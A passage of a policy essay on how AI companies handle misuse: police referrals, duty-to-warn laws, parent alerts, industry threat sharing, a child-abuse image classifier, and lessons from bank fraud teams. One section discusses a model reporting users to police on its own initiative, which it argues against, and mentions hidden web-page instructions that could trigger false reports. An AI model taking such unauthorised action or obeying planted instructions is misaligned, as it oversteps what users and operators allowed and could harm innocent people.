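Whether the broad rule is worse than the strict one depends on what happens after a referral. Suppose each attacker would kill one person, and police prevent one killing in four when they have a referral. The broad rule then saves one life on average, and the strict rule saves half a life. Police visits would cancel out that gain if about one in every 1,000 visits to the extra harmless people ended in a death. Visits are probably a good deal safer than that, so the broad rule is better if deaths from visits are the only harm it causes.

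Police may also frighten, search or detain some of those 490 people, and other users may stop confiding in the chatbot once they hear about it. That could make the broad rule less effective, because it catches four of the five dangerous users only if all five keep writing down what they intend. If half of them stopped, the rule would catch about two, and police would still receive the names of about 500 harmless people.

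### What police can do with a referral

Police can decide whom to visit first by checking their own records for earlier violence, crisis calls or access to guns, which is information that no AI company has or should have. Suppose three of the four dangerous users have such a record, as do 25 of the 500 harmless ones. Police could then start with 28 people instead of 504, and about 11% of those 28 would be dangerous. The check would miss one dangerous user, and it would draw extra attention to people with a history of mental illness, most of whom are harmless.

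After that, officers can talk to the person or their family, seek a warrant or, in some places, ask a court to remove their guns temporarily. Often they can't do much more, because having violent thoughts isn't a crime. A company shouldn't assume a referral has dealt with the danger, and it should still look for new accounts opened by the same person.

The contents of the referral also matter. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer argues that OpenAI passed on his client's messages without ChatGPT's replies. Without the replies, a reader may be unable to tell whether a sentence such as "then I'd kill them all" is part of an angry confession or a response to the chatbot's request for the next line of a story. Diniz (2026), in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*, reports that experts question the limits of such evidence and stress the importance of full context.

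A referral should therefore include both sides of the relevant exchange, the reasons for concern and any signs that the threat may not be real, and leave out the user's unrelated conversations. The company should first check whether the account was stolen, if that takes only minutes. Otherwise a thief like the one who used Ben's password could get armed officers sent to a sleeping teenager's house.

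If the user is an operator's customer, the provider should phone the operator for a name immediately instead of sending the usual warning email.

### Should the law require companies to warn?

Giansante argues that companies shouldn't set their own thresholds for reporting when they face no consequences for getting them wrong. Banks must report transactions that look like money laundering, and health professionals have duties to report patients who seriously threaten others. AI companies have no comparable duty, although they may see the same warning signs. A company may lose customers if it makes an unnecessary report, and it will usually never find out if it was wrong to stay silent. Companies therefore have a reason not to report, at least until a case becomes as notorious as Tumbler Ridge.

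In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) opposes a wider duty to report to police. He argues that it would encourage companies to monitor users more closely, and that the same logic would extend to email, text messages and stored documents. He would start by making companies publish their thresholds and the number of disclosures they make each year.

Privacy is a strong objection to new surveillance, but Tumbler Ridge didn't involve any, because OpenAI had already scanned the conversations and its staff had read them. A reporting law could cover only what reviewers find and, like the law on child abuse images, impose no duty to search. This wouldn't remove Geist's worry entirely, because a company that fears a fine for each missed threat will tell its reviewers to refer anything doubtful. The penalty should therefore be for ignoring a reviewer's finding, not for failing to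 predict an attack.

A duty to warn could also discourage people from seeking help. Someone with violent thoughts that horrify them may talk to a chatbot because they're afraid to tell a person, and fear of a police visit could stop them from doing even that. Many therapy patients talk despite a similar risk, but a therapist can explain the limits of confidentiality at the start, ask questions and judge the answers over several weeks, while a reviewer usually sees only text from a stranger. Companies should therefore explain in plain language what they would report, and make clear that they wouldn't report unwanted thoughts, fiction or anger without signs of real intent. This would reassure some people, though probably not the most frightened.

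The third concern is that officers who arrive expecting a mass shooter may hurt a confused or suicidal person. The danger is greater for people who already have reason to fear the police. Referrals could go first to a specialist unit that checks records and can send a mental-health worker when that is safer. The analogy with banks supports this, because their reports go to a financial intelligence agency rather than to patrol officers. Canadian officials have reportedly discussed a similar arrangement with OpenAI, in which Canadian experts would assess flagged conversations. Such a unit would need to work nights and weekends to avoid adding another delay like the one in San Francisco.

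Companies should have a narrow duty to report threats. If trained reviewers conclude that a user poses a credible threat of serious violence, the company should have to tell a specialist unit within a day, even if the threat isn't imminent, and immediately if an attack may be close. A manager who overrules a reviewer's recommendation to report a user should have to record the reasons. Geist's annual figures should come with the duty, because without them nobody could tell whether companies were sending the unit many reports about harmless people.

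That duty shouldn't extend to ordinary misuse. Police would have nothing useful to do about Marta's eleven requests for exploit code, and a call to her hospital could get her fired. Warning other companies about an attacker is a separate decision with its own risks.

### Parents and trusted contacts

A parent can sometimes help when police would make things worse. OpenAI lets parents link their accounts to their teenagers'. Parents can't read the conversations, but OpenAI may notify them by email, text message or phone alert if its system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. The notification includes only what the parent needs to keep the teenager safe.

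Since July 2026, OpenAI has also told parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. Constantin reports that OpenAI is working on alerts for temporary pauses too. These would be an improvement, because a pause may come while the problem is still small enough for a family to handle.

These notices miss teenagers whose parents never linked an account, and some of those teenagers may come from the families with the most serious problems. A notice can also endanger a teenager who is distressed because a parent is hurting them, or who has told the chatbot something that could get them thrown out of the house. A reviewer should look for signs of either situation before sending a notice, and choose a helpline or child-protection agency instead if the parent may be the problem.

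Telling parents can't replace a referral to the police. Van Rootselaar's first victims were members of her own family. If a teenager seems likely to attack someone at home, the company needs to tell the police before the parents or at the same time, so that a parent doesn't confront an armed child alone.

OpenAI announced in April 2026 that it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact, whom it would notify when the user may need support. This avoids most objections to a referral because the user chooses the person in advance. It suits suicidal crises better than planned attacks, since someone who intends to kill others is unlikely to name a person who would stop them. Users should be able to change the contact easily, particularly after leaving an abusive partner.

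### Should the model contact anyone itself?

In all of these cases, a person at the company decided whether to call. An AI agent with access to email could write to the police itself, but Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules against their models doing so on their own initiative. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude tells it to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now. Anthropic accepts that such whistleblowing could be right in principle, but it doesn't think Claude's judgement is good enough yet, and it says society has no system for handling such reports. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, doesn't allow them to act as enforcers of law or morality and gives whistleblowing as an example.

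The companies are right not to let models report people to outsiders on their own. A model usually sees one conversation and can't phone a hospital, compare login records or ask a colleague. A web page could contain hidden instructions to report an innocent person. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so if they misjudged one kind of story, they could send thousands of mistaken reports to the police in a night.

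The best argument for letting a model call the police is speed. A model can react in seconds, while Anthropic took from Friday to Tuesday in the San Francisco case. Faster human review would solve that problem without giving the model this power. When a customer has zero data retention, perhaps nobody at the provider will ever read the threat. The system can then send an urgent alert to the operator, who knows the user and can read the text.

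The model can still help within the conversation. ChatGPT already tries to calm the situation, directs people to local crisis services and, in the most serious cases, tells them to seek emergency help. A crisis-support app could also offer a button that calls a counsellor or the user's trusted contact. The operator would have approved this action and the user would know about it in advance, so the model wouldn't be deciding on its own whom to tell.

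## What should companies share with one another about misuse?

Someone banned from one AI model may still have their fake website, their social media accounts and access to a rival's model. Sophia (2026), writing for Reuters, describes a dating scam that targeted Indonesian men. The scammers used ChatGPT to write ads and probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. OpenAI could close their ChatGPT accounts, but other companies presumably ran the ads and handled the payments. Banned groups also come back with different tools. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian propaganda campaign that was trying to make videos with other companies' AI a year after OpenAI first wrote about it.

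Companies can warn one another by sharing threat intelligence, which is information about who is misusing systems and how. Recipients can act faster when this information identifies someone more precisely, but a mistake then does more harm.

### From tactics to names

The table runs from the least personal information to the most personal.

| What a company shares | What a recipient can do with it | How quickly it goes out of date |
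|---|---|---|
| Tactics, such as asking a model to hide signs that the writer is Russian | Look for the same pattern and write a new check | Slowly, because changing a method takes work |
| Detection tools, such as an image classifier | Run them on its own traffic | Over months, as new kinds of material appear |
| File hashes | Find copies of a known image or program | Years for a photo; sometimes hours for malware, which attackers can easily alter |
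| Technical indicators, such as domains and network addresses | Block links and search old logs | Days or weeks; a network address may soon belong to someone else |
| Account identifiers, such as emails and usernames | Find the same person's account | When the person changes them, or when a phone number passes to a new owner |

An image's ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel. Child-safety teams therefore also use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone resizes or compresses the image. OpenAI recommends Meta's PDQ, a free perceptual hashing tool. Allowing looser matches catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent images that look similar.

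Companies should share the least personal information needed to stop the misuse. When Priya first saw the 40 pesticide requests, the only identifiers she had were Ben's. If she had sent his email address to other tutoring companies at 09:30, they might have banned him for a thief's requests. By the afternoon she could have sent them the thief's device ID, which would have been more useful and fairer to Ben.

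### A fake think tank, from ban to publication

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the company traced AI-written social media posts to a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia, where it doesn't offer its models. OpenAI banned the accounts, whose users had hidden their location with VPNs and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clues that they were Russian.

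Many of the posts promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel, so the investigators examined its website. OpenAI's models hadn't written the articles there. Of the 36 articles the investigators checked, 34 were copied from elsewhere, some of them credited to the wrong author. The site also ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia.

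OpenAI should then have warned the companies that carried the posts: Substack, Telegram, X, LinkedIn and Meta, which owns Facebook. It doesn't mention doing so, though it may have told them privately. OpenAI was examining the website by 17 July and published its findings on 25 August, so a platform that relied on the public report could have waited more than five weeks for a warning. The report names only two Telegram channels, although one operator had made logos for a dozen. Telegram would have needed a private list to find the rest.

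OpenAI linked to copied articles and their originals, so outsiders can check much of what it published about the website. Fortune (2026) contacted one listed author, who hadn't known the institute was using her name, and found that some listed experts had died before the institute was founded. Web archives showed nothing published on the site before October 2025. The institute insists it is a legitimate think tank.

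The link to Russia is much harder to check, because it depends on prompts and login records that only OpenAI has. OpenAI doesn't say how many accounts it banned. It acknowledges that it can't determine how the operators were connected to a few people in Israel who seem to have represented the institute. It also judged the campaign's immediate impact to be limited, which makes the report more credible, since a company could easily exaggerate the threats it stops. Future reports should state when the company warned each platform and whether the platform found the same activity.

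### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement on sharing information about weaknesses in models (including jailbreaks, which get around a model's safeguards), threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Under the rules in the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving their safeguards or testing their models.

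Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and used the results to improve their defences, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum hasn't published how many items they shared or how many attacks this stopped, so outsiders can't judge how much members use the channel. It plans a trial with AI companies outside the Forum, which would help. Sharing does much less against someone who downloads an open model and runs it privately, because there is no account to close.

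### Lantern and the hash lists

Lantern, run by the Tech Coalition, an industry group, covers child sexual exploitation and publishes far more about its work. It had 31 members at the end of 2025, including three financial institutions. That year they shared 983,602 items, which Lantern calls signals, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*.

| Type of signal | Number in 2025 | Share |
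|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | 574,702 | 58.4% |
| Hashes | 369,230 | 37.5% |
| Keywords and AI prompts | 32,729 | 3.3% |
| Account information | 6,941 | 0.7% |

Account information is the smallest category, but it can be the most valuable. Meta shared details of a suspected abuse network, and the payments company Block used them to find 18 linked Cash App accounts. Without those details, Block would have had difficulty recognising that the payments were connected with child abuse. Police later made several arrests.

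To join, a company has to pass a legal and security review and sign an agreement with the other members. Signals must be necessary and proportionate. If the suspected offender is a child, members have to take extra care to verify the information, and they send it only to the company directly concerned.

It's harder to tell whether Lantern is becoming more effective. The figures for 2024 come from the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*.

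| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that shared signals | 8 | 15 |
| Accounts acted against | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Web addresses acted against | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Pieces of content acted against | 7,048 | 17,778 |

Twice as many companies contributed, yet action against accounts fell by 69%. Companies report these results voluntarily, so changes in how they count may explain part of the fall. But the Tech Coalition acknowledges that members are sharing less account information and that some signals are stale by the time other members see them. It now wants members to prioritise recent events and share several details about each offender.

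AI companies have had little visible part in this sharing so far. Members shared 5,641 signals about AI-generated or AI-altered material in 2025, up from 327 the year before, but all of them came from social media companies. Most were links to services that make fake nude pictures of real people. OpenAI joined in November 2026 and could share information that social networks rarely see, such as the prompts people use to try to make these pictures.

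Companies outside Lantern can still use hash lists. The US clearinghouse, NCMEC, offers hash lists of known abuse material, including AI-generated images. The Internet Watch Foundation in Britain has a matching service for small businesses that requires little technical skill. Most of Anthropic's reports to NCMEC began with a hash match, so a small image-generation company should set up matching before it buys more complex tools. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism runs a similar database for terrorist material.

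### MITRE and the missing government centre

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, opened an AI incident-sharing scheme in 2024. Organisations can report attacks on their AI systems and, if MITRE accepts them as members, receive anonymised reports from others. The scheme is better suited to dealing with a hijacked chatbot than with a customer who uses one to write scam messages.

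The US government has promised a dedicated centre, the AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. President Trump's AI Action Plan proposed it and gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security and two other bodies, Cybersecurity Dive reported. In February 2026, an official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told reporters that talks were continuing and that he didn't know when they would finish (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). CISA does have a voluntary process for sharing information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, set out in a playbook (CISA, 2025).

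Since then, attention has moved to a White House task force on AI that doesn't include CISA. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that experts worry the task force could struggle to work with power companies and other critical services without CISA. On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage such companies to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). AI companies should agree on whom to call at each other's offices without waiting for the centre.

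### OpenAI's image classifier

Hash matching can't find a new image, so OpenAI released a classifier on 16 November 2026 that estimates whether an unfamiliar image shows child sexual abuse and whether AI may have made it. NCMEC helped to train and test it. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that approved organisations can use the classifier for free if they have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. Coop, ROOST's free review tool, can now run the classifier.

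Newsroom America lists the early results.

| Who tested it | Result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, on images its users uploaded | An estimated 48% fewer flags than its existing tool, for roughly the same number of abusive images found |
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material |
| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban |
| SafetyKit | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving sexualised drawings or animations of children |

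OpenAI's result is the most useful for a company with a similar tool, because reviewers would look at about half as many images to find the same abuse. The other three measure different things. SafetyKit's figure doesn't show how many innocent drawings the classifier would flag, and the low share of bans at invideo AI could reflect false alarms or a lenient policy. Even among high-confidence flags at fal, reviewers didn't confirm 28% as new abuse material, so no company should ban people on the classifier's score alone.

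OpenAI also published results showing where the classifier performs badly. It caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for other racial groups, according to *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026). In that test, the classifier was between 2.5 and 4 times as likely to miss an abuse image of a Black child as one of a child from another racial group. Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for disclosing this and want it to find the cause. One of them, Camille François, is at ROOST, which worked with OpenAI on the launch, but the criticism relies on OpenAI's own figures.

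A gap like this becomes more serious as more companies adopt the tool. When platforms use different classifiers, one may catch an image that another misses, but if they all use OpenAI's, the same children go unprotected on every platform. ROOST is studying how accurate several detection tools are, which should help companies choose a second one with different weaknesses.

### What the law makes companies report

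All the sharing described so far is voluntary. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act require developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents to officials, not to other companies.

California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours to alert an authority if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury. For misuse, the main threshold is a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model must have contributed in a specified way, such as by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. New York's act uses much the same definition, and from January 2027 it will give developers 72 hours to report.

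The EU's threshold is far lower. One death, serious harm to someone's health or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure can meet it if the AI directly or indirectly led to the harm. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

| Case | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Marta's blocked requests for exploit code | No | No |
| The fake think tank | No | Probably not |
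| A man poisons his wife with a chatbot's help | No | Probably |
| Criminals direct a model step by step through an attack that does $2 billion of damage | Probably not, because people were in control | Probably |
| A model's expert advice helps someone release a nerve agent that seriously injures 60 people | Yes | Yes |

Almost none of the misuse that companies ban people for would meet the American reporting thresholds. A blocked attempt to make a nerve agent doesn't meet them either, even though other companies would badly want to know about it. California also keeps the reports confidential and will publish only anonymised annual summaries, so the reports can't warn other companies.

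The Forum argues that companies should share near misses through voluntary channels, and that they will share less if doing so exposes them to reporting duties. It has an interest in that conclusion, since its members are the companies that would have to report. The argument is still persuasive for early suspicions. But once a company knows that an incident meets the legal threshold, it should have to report the incident even if it has already told its competitors.

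### When one company's mistake spreads

The most serious objection to sharing names is that one false positive could get someone banned everywhere. Suppose a company shares 1,000 account identifiers, 50 of which belong to innocent people, and everyone on the list has an account with each of four other companies. If those companies ban automatically, they will wrongly ban 200 accounts. Suppose instead that each company reviews what the person did on its own service, and that the review confirms 2% of the false cases and 95% of the true ones, as in the earlier example. Together, the companies will then wrongly ban about 4 accounts and miss 190 of the 3,800 that belong to real offenders. For most kinds of misuse, avoiding about 196 wrongful bans is worth missing those 190 accounts.

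Lantern requires this kind of review. Members may act only when they find a breach of their own rules, and the programme doesn't support automatic enforcement. But in its *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment*, which the Tech Coalition commissioned before the launch, BSR warned that smaller companies might not be able to review every signal by hand. BSR added that legal pressure could lead companies to act on signals automatically. In 2025, 22 members looked up signals through a web page and only five connected their software directly. The Tech Coalition wants more members to connect directly, which will save time but make automatic bans easier.

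As with appeals, reviewers should form their own view before they see the other company's verdict. Companies also have to guard against circular evidence. Suppose one company warns another about Marta, and the second bans her because of the warning and reports the ban back. The first company may take the ban as confirmation of its suspicion, even though both decisions are based on the same eleven flags.

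Each shared identifier should come with a date, an expiry date, the reason for sharing it, and a note of whether a person confirmed the violation or the company acted only on someone else's warning. When an appeal succeeds, the company should send a correction to everyone who received the identifier, and the recipients should reconsider any decision that relied on it. Lantern members deleted 44,210 of their own signals in 2025, some because of Lantern's data-retention rules, but deleting a signal doesn't reopen an account that another company has already closed.

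### Privacy and competition law

Sharing lets a company learn things about its users that they never told it. A person may accept that OpenAI reads a flagged chat without expecting a payments company to hear about it. The GDPR's limit on unnecessary data also applies to sharing, so sharing a hash of an image is much easier to justify than sharing a chat history.

A shared database could also let police search many companies' data at once. Lantern members therefore agree not to accept contributions from governments and to challenge government attempts to gain access. According to BSR, they must disclose any such attempt within 14 days. The rule is strong, but a member that receives a secret court order may be unable to follow it.

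Competition law is a separate problem, because rival companies that agree not to serve someone may be organising an illegal boycott. They can reduce the risk by sharing facts and deciding separately what to do, which also protects innocent users. The Forum says its legal arrangements comply with competition law. A 2015 US law protects companies that share technical warnings about cyberattacks, but Congress has been renewing it for short periods. In February, FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, called for a long-term renewal, and by mid-November the law was again close to expiring. Even if renewed, it wouldn't clearly cover sharing a list of propagandists or child abusers.

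The government's new forum for discussing threats to critical services lacks the liability protections that made executives willing to speak openly in the one it replaced, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Without them, companies will probably have their lawyers remove the most useful details before sharing anything.

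### Sharing about model copying

In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's owner, Alphabet, announced plans to share information through the Forum about Chinese efforts to copy their models. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) calls this a strong first step. A copied model may lack the original's safeguards, which is a safety reason to prevent copying. But copying also costs the three companies money, and they would have the same financial reason to stop a harmless competitor.

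The Forum's agreement covers attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them. A rival that pays for an account and saves the answers doesn't clearly fit that description. Innocent developers can also look like copiers. For example, Anthropic's check for reasoning extraction sometimes blocks a developer who only asked for a "reasoning" field. If the three companies exchanged customers' names, that developer could lose access to most of the best models within a week.

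Companies should share the methods people use to copy their models, such as patterns of prompts, but withhold customers' names unless there is strong evidence of fraud, such as hundreds of accounts opened with stolen cards. An outside administrator should keep this information separate from warnings about weapons and child abuse. Companies should also publish how many customers they restrict because of the shared information, so that outsiders can tell whether a safety channel has become a way to keep out competitors.

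### What attackers learn from publication

Publishing how a company caught someone can help the next attacker avoid the same mistake. BSR raised this concern about Lantern and suggested giving sensitive details to a small group while publishing the rest. The Forum already does something similar, and plans to give other organisations some tools it considers too dangerous to release publicly.

OpenAI's report on the fake think tank gets this balance roughly right. It describes errors that anyone could find on the website, including a German coalition called "Svetofor", a Slavic word for a traffic light that a machine translator had apparently left unchanged. It doesn't explain how OpenAI connected the ChatGPT accounts to one another, which would have been more useful to the people running the site. They can correct a mistranslated word in a minute, but they would need far longer to replace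 dozens of copied articles and find real experts willing to sign them.

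## How do payment fraud teams handle the same steps?

Banks have been stopping suspicious customers for much longer than AI companies have, and the law sets deadlines for much of what banks do. They also learn more from their mistakes, because when a fraudulent payment gets through, somebody usually complains about a specific sum of money.

### A stolen debit card

Rosa, a hypothetical customer of an American bank, is asleep at 02:10 when a thief uses her debit card number to buy $300 headphones. The bank's model gives the payment a risk score of 22 out of 100, and the bank approves it. Ten minutes later the thief tries to buy a $900 laptop for delivery to an unfamiliar address. This payment scores 74, so the bank sends a confirmation request to Rosa's phone. She doesn't answer, and the bank declines the payment.

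The thief sees only "Payment declined. Please contact your bank." A thief who saw "wrong security code" would know which detail to fix, and a shop that saw "not enough money" would learn about Rosa's finances. The bank texts Rosa the shop's name and the amount, and asks whether she made the payment. It can give her details that it withholds from the thief because they are different people, but when an AI misuse check fires, the user who needs the explanation is usually also the suspect.

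Rosa replies "no" at 07:30. The bank blocks the card, and an analyst reviewing the night's payments finds the headphone purchase, which Rosa then disputes.

*Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* (Benton, 2025) sets out the US rules for debit cards and electronic transfers. The bank has to show that Rosa authorised the payment, and if it can't, she wins the dispute. The bank must correct an error within one business day of finding it. Credit cards come under a separate rule, *Billing error resolution*, from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator.

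| | Debit card or transfer | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's deadline | 60 days after the bank sends the statement | 60 days after the lender sends the statement, in writing |
| Time to investigate | 10 business days, or 45 calendar days if the bank provisionally returns the money; 90 in some cases, including point-of-sale debit purchases | Two billing cycles, and never more than 90 days |
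| The money meanwhile | The bank may hold back up to $50 of the provisional refund | The customer needn't pay the disputed amount |
| If the customer loses | Written explanation and a right to request the documents used | Written explanation |

A credit card lender that misses its deadline generally has to refund the customer, even if it later finds evidence that the charge was correct. It also can't close an account solely because the customer disputed a charge in good faith.

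The developer OpenAI warned for "Cyber Abuse" had none of these protections and had to contest the accusation without seeing the evidence. AI companies could bear the burden of proof for most bans, as banks do, since they usually hold the conversation and can point to the passage that broke the rule.

Some banks still make it harder for customers to get errors investigated. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E* lists demands that can improperly delay an investigation, such as a police report, a notarised affidavit or a visit to a branch. Benton suggests that a bank's compliance staff re-examine a sample of rejected claims to check whether the evidence justified each rejection.

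Finally, the analyst labels both of the thief's payments as fraud so that the bank can use them to retrain its model. The headphone payment is the more useful example because the model missed it. Fraud labels arrive slowly, since a customer like Rosa can wait until 60 days after her statement to complain. Some are also wrong, because customers forget purchases or lie about them.

Declined payments are harder to label. If Rosa had never replied, the bank wouldn't know whether it had stopped a thief or a customer who shops at night. It could let a small random sample of borderline payments through and wait for complaints, because it can refund the losses. An AI company can't test its check this way on requests for nerve agent instructions, because it couldn't undo the harm if someone used them.

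### What a false decline costs

A false decline is a legitimate payment that was refused. Its cost depends on what the customer does next, and the bank often can't see whether they used another card, bought from another shop or gave up.

Suppose a fraudulent $100 payment costs the bank and the shop $100 between them. Declining a legitimate payment loses $20 of profit and carries a 10% chance of losing a customer worth another $200, for an expected cost of $40. A confirmation request stops 90% of fraud, but 5% of honest customers abandon the purchase, which costs an average of $2 per honest customer asked. The formula used earlier for bans gives these thresholds.

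| Choice | Extra cost if honest | Extra loss prevented if fraud | Choose it above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for confirmation instead of approving | $2 | $90 | 2.2% |
| Decline instead of approving | $40 | $100 | 29% |
| Decline instead of asking for confirmation | $38 | $10 | 79% |

A team that counted only the $20 of immediate profit would decline payments at a 17% chance of fraud instead of 29%, and would turn away many good customers without noticing the loss. If the team can ask for confirmation, it should rarely decline a payment outright. The amounts here are invented, but a bank can estimate most of them from its own records. It could estimate the lost future business by comparing the later spending of honest customers who scored just above and just below its cut-off.

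European law requires an extra check, called strong customer authentication, for many electronic payments. Customers must prove who they are with at least two of three things: something they know, something they have and a physical trait such as a fingerprint. On 27 November 2025, the EU provisionally agreed to replace PSD2, the directive that sets the current rules, according to DLA Piper's *PSD3 and PSR* (2026). Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026) dates the final compromise texts to 23 April 2026 and lists tighter authentication rules among the main effects on firms.

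At the end of July, Ifrim (2026) described the texts as about to be adopted. SZA's *PSD3 & PSR* (2026) estimated in February that the new rules would apply in the second half of 2027 at the earliest, and possibly not until early 2028. Morrison Foerster's *PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation* explains that the rules will require payment companies to monitor transactions for unusual risk and behaviour, and will let them exchange specified information about fraud. Companies will also have to check that a payee's name matches the account number on transfers that existing rules don't cover.

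### A transfer to a scammer

An identity check is little help when the real customer makes the payment. Tom, a hypothetical pensioner, gets a call from someone who claims to work for his bank and tells him to move £6,000 to a "safe account". This is authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. It costs more than £500 million a year in the UK, according to Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023).

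The bank's model gives the transfer a high score because the payee is new and the sum is large. The app shows a warning, but the caller has told Tom to expect one, so he taps through it. The bank then holds the payment.

UK banks used to have until the end of the next business day to complete a transfer. Since 30 October 2024, they have been able to take up to three business days longer if they suspect that someone other than the payer is acting dishonestly. Financial Institutions News' *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024) explains that the bank must have reasonable grounds for this suspicion by the original deadline. For Tom's transfer, the bank needs those grounds by Tuesday night and can then hold the money until Friday.

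*Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), from the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, says that an unusual payment isn't necessarily suspicious. To delay Tom's payment, the bank needs an objective factual basis, and it must tell him why it is holding the money and what he can do to help it decide. If the delay makes him late with a credit card bill, the bank has to cover the resulting fee and interest, but not wider losses, such as those from missing an investment.

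On Tuesday an analyst calls and asks Tom to hang up and ring the number on the back of his card. He does, realises what has happened and cancels the transfer. The analyst labels the transfer an attempted scam and alerts the bank that holds the "safe account". The FCA encourages this alert but doesn't require it. If Tom had insisted on paying, the analyst could have used the delay to try to dissuade him. But the power to delay a payment doesn't give the bank any new grounds for refusing it on Friday.

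AI companies could copy the limits on this power. A safety suspension should come with a reason and a latest end date. To impose one, the company should need facts about the case as well as a high score for unusual behaviour. The suspension should end early if the facts become clear, as with a delayed payment.

If Tom had lost the money, his bank would probably have had to repay him, because since October 2024 the UK has required banks to reimburse many victims of these scams. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* estimates that losses through Faster Payments, the UK's instant transfer system, fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. Ramsey's *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* adds that the number of scams fell by nearly 35,000 a year and that more victims got their money back.

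This is encouraging evidence that banks prevent more fraud when they have to pay for it. But banks also gained the power to delay payments that same month, which may explain some of the improvement. Scammers may also have moved to payment methods that the £73 million figure doesn't cover.

An American in Tom's position would have much weaker rights than Rosa. In *Statement for the Record*, Rust (2026) told Congress on behalf of a consumer group that US law generally treats these scam payments as authorised, so any refund is voluntary. The new EU rules fall in between, giving consumers a conditional right to a refund when a criminal impersonates their payment provider, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*.

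### Whether scam warnings work

Tom's bank showed him a warning at the right moment, and it made no difference. *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud*, research for the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, suggests that banks may do better to save warnings for risky payments, because people who see one every time may get into the habit of dismissing them. In a survey reported in Finextra's *Banks scam warnings failing to stop their customers taking risks*, only 33% of UK adults said they read their bank's fraud warnings before paying.

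In a more hopeful result, National Australia Bank customers who received warnings abandoned A$48.5 million of payments in a two-month period, according to Finextra's *NAB scam warnings help Australians abandon suspect payments*. That total could include legitimate payments and payments customers would have abandoned anyway. Some customers may also have paid the scammer another way.

A randomised trial can deal with some of these problems. *Experimental evidence on Educational Tips and Warnings within a Digital Payment App* proposes comparing general tips, tips about a specific scam and a visual warning, each shown just before the user confirms a payment in a simulated banking app. The trial would also measure overconfidence, because someone who has just read a tip may trust their own judgement too much. A good result would still need to be confirmed with real payments, because participants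 in a simulation don't have a scammer on the phone telling them to ignore the screen.

A specific question may work better than a general warning because the bank can act on the answer. BioCatch's *Future of friction in payments* describes how Santander UK handles purchases on Facebook Marketplace, where scams cost its customers nearly £6.5 million in 2023. The bank shows a warning about that kind of scam and asks whether the customer has seen the item in person. If not, it refuses the transfer and suggests safer ways to pay. This stops customers who are merely careless, but a scammer can still coach a customer to lie.

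Banks can also use warnings against their customers. *Banks denying refunds to scam victims who ignore new warnings*, an investigation by the UK consumer group Which?, found that banks used ignored warnings as a reason to refuse refunds under an earlier voluntary code. AI companies should avoid this mistake. If Marta dismisses a routine cybersecurity notice, she has probably just stopped reading notices, so a reviewer shouldn't treat the dismissal as evidence of intent.

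### Secret reports to the government

If the thief who used Rosa's card also stole from the bank's other customers, the bank may have to file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency. The rule, in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, covers suspicious transactions that total at least $5,000. For most crimes the threshold rises to $25,000 if the bank can't identify a suspect, according to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for bank examiners.

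The bank has 30 days to file its report after it first detects the relevant facts, or up to 60 if it needs time to identify a suspect. If the crime is ongoing and needs immediate attention, the bank must also telephone law enforcement at once. It keeps the report and the supporting evidence for five years.

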